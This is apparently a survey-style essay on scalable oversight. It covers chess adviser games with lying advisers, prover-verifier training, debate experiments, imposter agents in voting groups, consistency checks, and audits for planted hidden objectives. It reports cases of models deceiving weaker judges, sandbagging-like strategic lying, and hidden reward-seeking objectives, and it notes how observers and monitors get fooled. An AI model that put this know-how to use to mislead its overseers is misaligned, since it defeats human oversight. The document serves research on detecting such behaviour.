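The theorems usually assume that the observer performs its checks correctly and that an honest helper can give answers the observer can follow. Chess is convenient for testing both assumptions because programs far stronger than any person can score every piece of advice afterwards. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a player a much stronger adviser who wants the player either to win or to lose. The player knows how likely each motive is, but not which one the adviser has.

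Suppose the player wins 50% of its games alone, 90% by always obeying a friendly adviser and 10% by always obeying a hostile one. Always obeying then improves its results only if the adviser is friendly more than half the time. Miller and colleagues want to know whether a player that chooses which advice to follow can still benefit when a friendly adviser is less likely than that. They would train the players by machine learning and look for the probability of a friendly adviser below which the player ignores all advice. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging than one of 40%. They would also have the player choose a move first, then either keep it or switch to a suggested one, to see whether the advice has any influence.

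A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to the player it is advising but fail several moves later. A friendly adviser can also struggle to persuade the player, because the strongest move can look bizarre to a weaker player. Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. The player can therefore rely only on what it can work out about the moves, not on how an adviser talks.

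### Deception Chess

Members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of this with people in 2023. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which the player, Alex, had three advisers and knew that two of them were lying. Alex was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane estimated the rating of the opponent, a computer program, at 1200 to 1300. Alex won, although by the standard rating formula a player rated 850 scores on average about 9% of the available points against one rated 1250.

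Afterwards, though, he gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging moves and made little effort to test the advisers, and he treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. He got useful help from the group without knowing whom to trust, which fits the idea that judging a move is easier than finding one.

This was a single, unusual game. One liar gave mostly good advice to build trust, but the opponent's position collapsed before he could exploit that trust. At one point he made up a warning that Alex's queen would get trapped on a certain square. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the made-up warning saved Alex from a move that the honest adviser had recommended. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed a simple winning line that involved a sacrifice, and Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious, which in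 the terms of interactive proofs was a failure of completeness.

The player in the second game was new to chess, and the gap in skill was wider. He lost after making a capture that a liar had suggested and the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. He was also short of time, had trouble with chess notation and thought there was only one liar. Zane never organised a third game, and one win and one loss are too few to show how the gap in skill affects the result.

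Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, used single chess positions instead of whole games. In one position, two advisers, both played by Willis, recommended different moves, and readers could question them. A reader with a rating of about 1450 asked both advisers detailed questions, pretended to distrust them, and ended up 75% confident in the liar. The liar's move turned a winning position into a losing one. The refutation began with a capture that the reader had never asked the honest adviser about. Even after seeing six moves of the engine's analysis, he couldn't tell why the position was lost.

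Under Willis's rules, the advisers answered only the questions put to them and didn't respond to each other. The theory of debate relies on the opponent to name the flaw, and here the observer had to find it. Letting the advisers argue doesn't always help, however. In another position, Willis wrote out a full exchange, and three readers, one of them rated 2100, all chose the weaker move. (The two moves were close in strength, as Willis conceded.)

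A hostile adviser may need only a few bad suggestions to ruin a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measures the opposite case, a player who rarely gets advice but gets excellent advice. One well-timed engine move raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. If bad advice hurts about as much as good advice helps, an adviser could be honest on 38 moves out of 40 and still ruin most games. A player with time to study five of the 40 suggestions closely, chosen at random, would have a 24% chance of including at least one of the two bad ones, and would still have to recognise it as bad.

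### Training models to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the helper to give answers that a weaker observer can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They rewarded a large model for solutions that a small model, the observer, rated as convincing. The solutions had to be correct when the large model played a helpful role and wrong when it played a misleading one. They also trained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, alternating between training the two models for several rounds.

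The researchers then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the large model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge, and late in training many were close to unintelligible. Solutions from the helpful role stayed as easy to judge as at the start, and more of them were correct. So training the large model against a small one also helped people judge its solutions.

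The evidence on soundness is weaker. People became worse at spotting errors in misleading solutions as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study with ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness only against models of the same kind as the helper, and they could try only a few ways of attacking the observer.

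Training worked when the observer had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the helper's computing power. Training was unstable when the observer had used only a ten-thousandth, and an observer as large as the helper didn't become harder to fool. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Classical interactive proofs don't limit how much more powerful the helper can be than the observer.

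A trained observer can also learn to judge solutions by their style rather than their mathematics. In the first round, the helpful and misleading solutions soon differed so much in style that a tiny model could tell them apart almost perfectly, so an observer could have done well without checking the mathematics. By the last round, the tiny model did no better than chance.

Helpful solutions were still correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness, about 60% of the time against 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while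 Kim and Lee's version of the older method reached 22.3%.

That removes the loss in accuracy, but 43% of the rewritten solutions had wrong answers, and an observer needs to tell which. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They suggest that the older method may have done so badly partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Both methods need training problems with known answers, so an observer has to hope that what the models learn carries over to problems whose answers nobody knows.

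### Debates and single advisers

Most debate experiments have used a short story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and support them with quotations that the judge knows are genuine. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, with people in all the roles, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in consultancies occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point to.

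In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debates. But an earlier study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people didn't help judges who were short of time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone in a 2024 study. Debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the text the questions were about, but the results were mixed in other cases.

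These results support the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when a quotation can settle the matter. A judge who has not read a story can still understand a sentence quoted from it. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a judge who lacks ability rather than information may see the decisive step of an argument and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested a single adviser with a gap of that kind. They gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, questioned Sonnet and accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18 (9.1%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

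Haiku was worse at catching Sonnet's honest mistakes than its lies. In ordinary runs on the same questions, Sonnet's first answer was wrong 47 times, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (14.9%) unchanged. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where the observer is weak too, while the experiment made Sonnet lie on every question, including the easy ones. A helper that could choose where to lie would probably succeed more than 9.1% of the time.

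The results on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25.0% of the right ones, so its approval was, if anything, evidence against an answer. In a stronger pair, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 36.9% of wrong first answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 73.5% of right ones. GPT-5.5's first answer was right 42% of the time overall and 59% of the time when Gemini accepted it without a change. Gemini's approval was therefore useful, but it accepted wrong answers far more often than the small soundness error in the theory allows. Tests with two scripted kinds of deception also can't establish the limit on false passes that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires.

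### When there may be no liar

The judge in a debate knows that one side is wrong. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied groups that don't know whether they contain a liar. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move of a chess game and voted, and in some games one of them was secretly arguing for bad moves. Each setting had 20 games. The table gives the median final position in hundredths of a pawn, where positive numbers favour the group:

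| Setting | No imposter | Strongest imposter |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warning that there may be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
| Agents see a separate detector's suspicions before voting | +93 | +30.5 |
| The detector silently expels suspects | – | +262 |

The warning made honest agents accuse each other, and sometimes themselves, when there was no imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that groups shouldn't police themselves, but their figures are more mixed. The warning lowered the median score by about 150 points without an imposter and raised it by about 430 with the strongest one. If medians behaved like averages, the warning would help overall whenever more than about a quarter of games had such an imposter. The figures are also noisy. Warned groups scored about 100 points higher with an imposter than without one, which is hard to believe is a real effect.

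A judge built from the same model as the agents missed 61% of imposters. The separate detector was a much smaller model, but it had learned from labelled conversations with earlier imposters, so it had data from outside the conversation it was judging. Expelling suspects worked best, but the task was easier in those games because the imposter was the same agent throughout, whereas in the other settings it changed from turn to turn.

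### Answers that contradict each other

No labelled examples exist for questions whose answers nobody knows, but an observer can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this for chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. They found a very strong chess engine that gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a crime to the defendant's record. An observer can recognise such mistakes without being good at chess or knowing the right legal decision.

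Suppose a helper gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass, a 60% chance that a strike will end, and a 20% chance that both will happen. The chance that at least one happens would then be 70 + 60 − 20 = 110%, which is impossible. Making the three numbers consistent would require changing them by a total of at least 10 percentage points, so the observer knows that at least one of them is wrong by 3.3 points or more, but not which one.

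In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure the size of such violations by the profit a trader could make from them. In the example, the trader sells two tickets, one for 70 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes and one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the strike happens. The trader also buys a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 only if both happen, which leaves $1.10. If neither event happens, the trader owes nothing. If one happens, the trader owes $1, and if both happen, the trader owes $2 but collects $1 from the third ticket. The profit is therefore at least 10 cents.

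Suppose the helper changes the last number to 42%. The chance of at least one event is then 88%, and there is nothing left to exploit. But if the true probabilities are 10%, 20% and 2%, all three forecasts are wrong by at least 40 points. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes some checks, such as whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails others, because it would give each of three candidates for one office a 50% chance.

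Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to make more accurate forecasts. Consistency can therefore be a useful sign of quality before the outcomes are known, among forecasters that are trying to be right. The correlation may not hold if a helper is trying to pass the check, or if a developer has trained a model to be consistent. As with any check that compares answers, the observer should ask the related questions in separate sessions.

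### Looking for a planted objective

A model can have a hidden objective without contradicting itself. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed the systems that score AI answers would reward, even when this didn't help the user. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed to identify it.

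This agrees with the theoretical reasons for wanting more than query access, but it is very little evidence. If exactly one of the four teams had been bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only query access. At 95% confidence, the single failure rules out only success rates above 95%, and the three successes rule out only rates below 37%. All four teams also studied the same model. The successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference, which matters because an outside auditor might obtain only one of them.

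*AuditBench* (2026) has many more cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering the user or a secret political loyalty. Asking the models about the behaviour directly doesn't reveal it. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so the tools can be compared on the same models. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but several that had worked well by themselves barely improved the agent's results.

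So the larger study doesn't repeat the simple pattern of the smaller one. The two don't directly conflict, since one compared teams of people with different access and the other compared tools used by an AI agent, which may also fail to make good use of evidence that a person would understand. Varied prompts are a good way to find behaviour that shows up in many conversations, but like all random testing, they are unlikely to find behaviour that needs a rare trigger input.

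The 56 models also amount to fewer than 56 independent cases, because they cover only 14 behaviours, with an average of four models for each. If a tool exposed 7 of the 14 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar behaviours would run from 23% to 77%. The 14 behaviours were not a random sample of those that arise by accident in ordinary training, so even a precise success rate might not apply to accidental behaviours.

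Every model in these two studies had something to find, so the studies don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. Suppose an audit detects 80% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. If one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, only about 14% of the alarms are correct.
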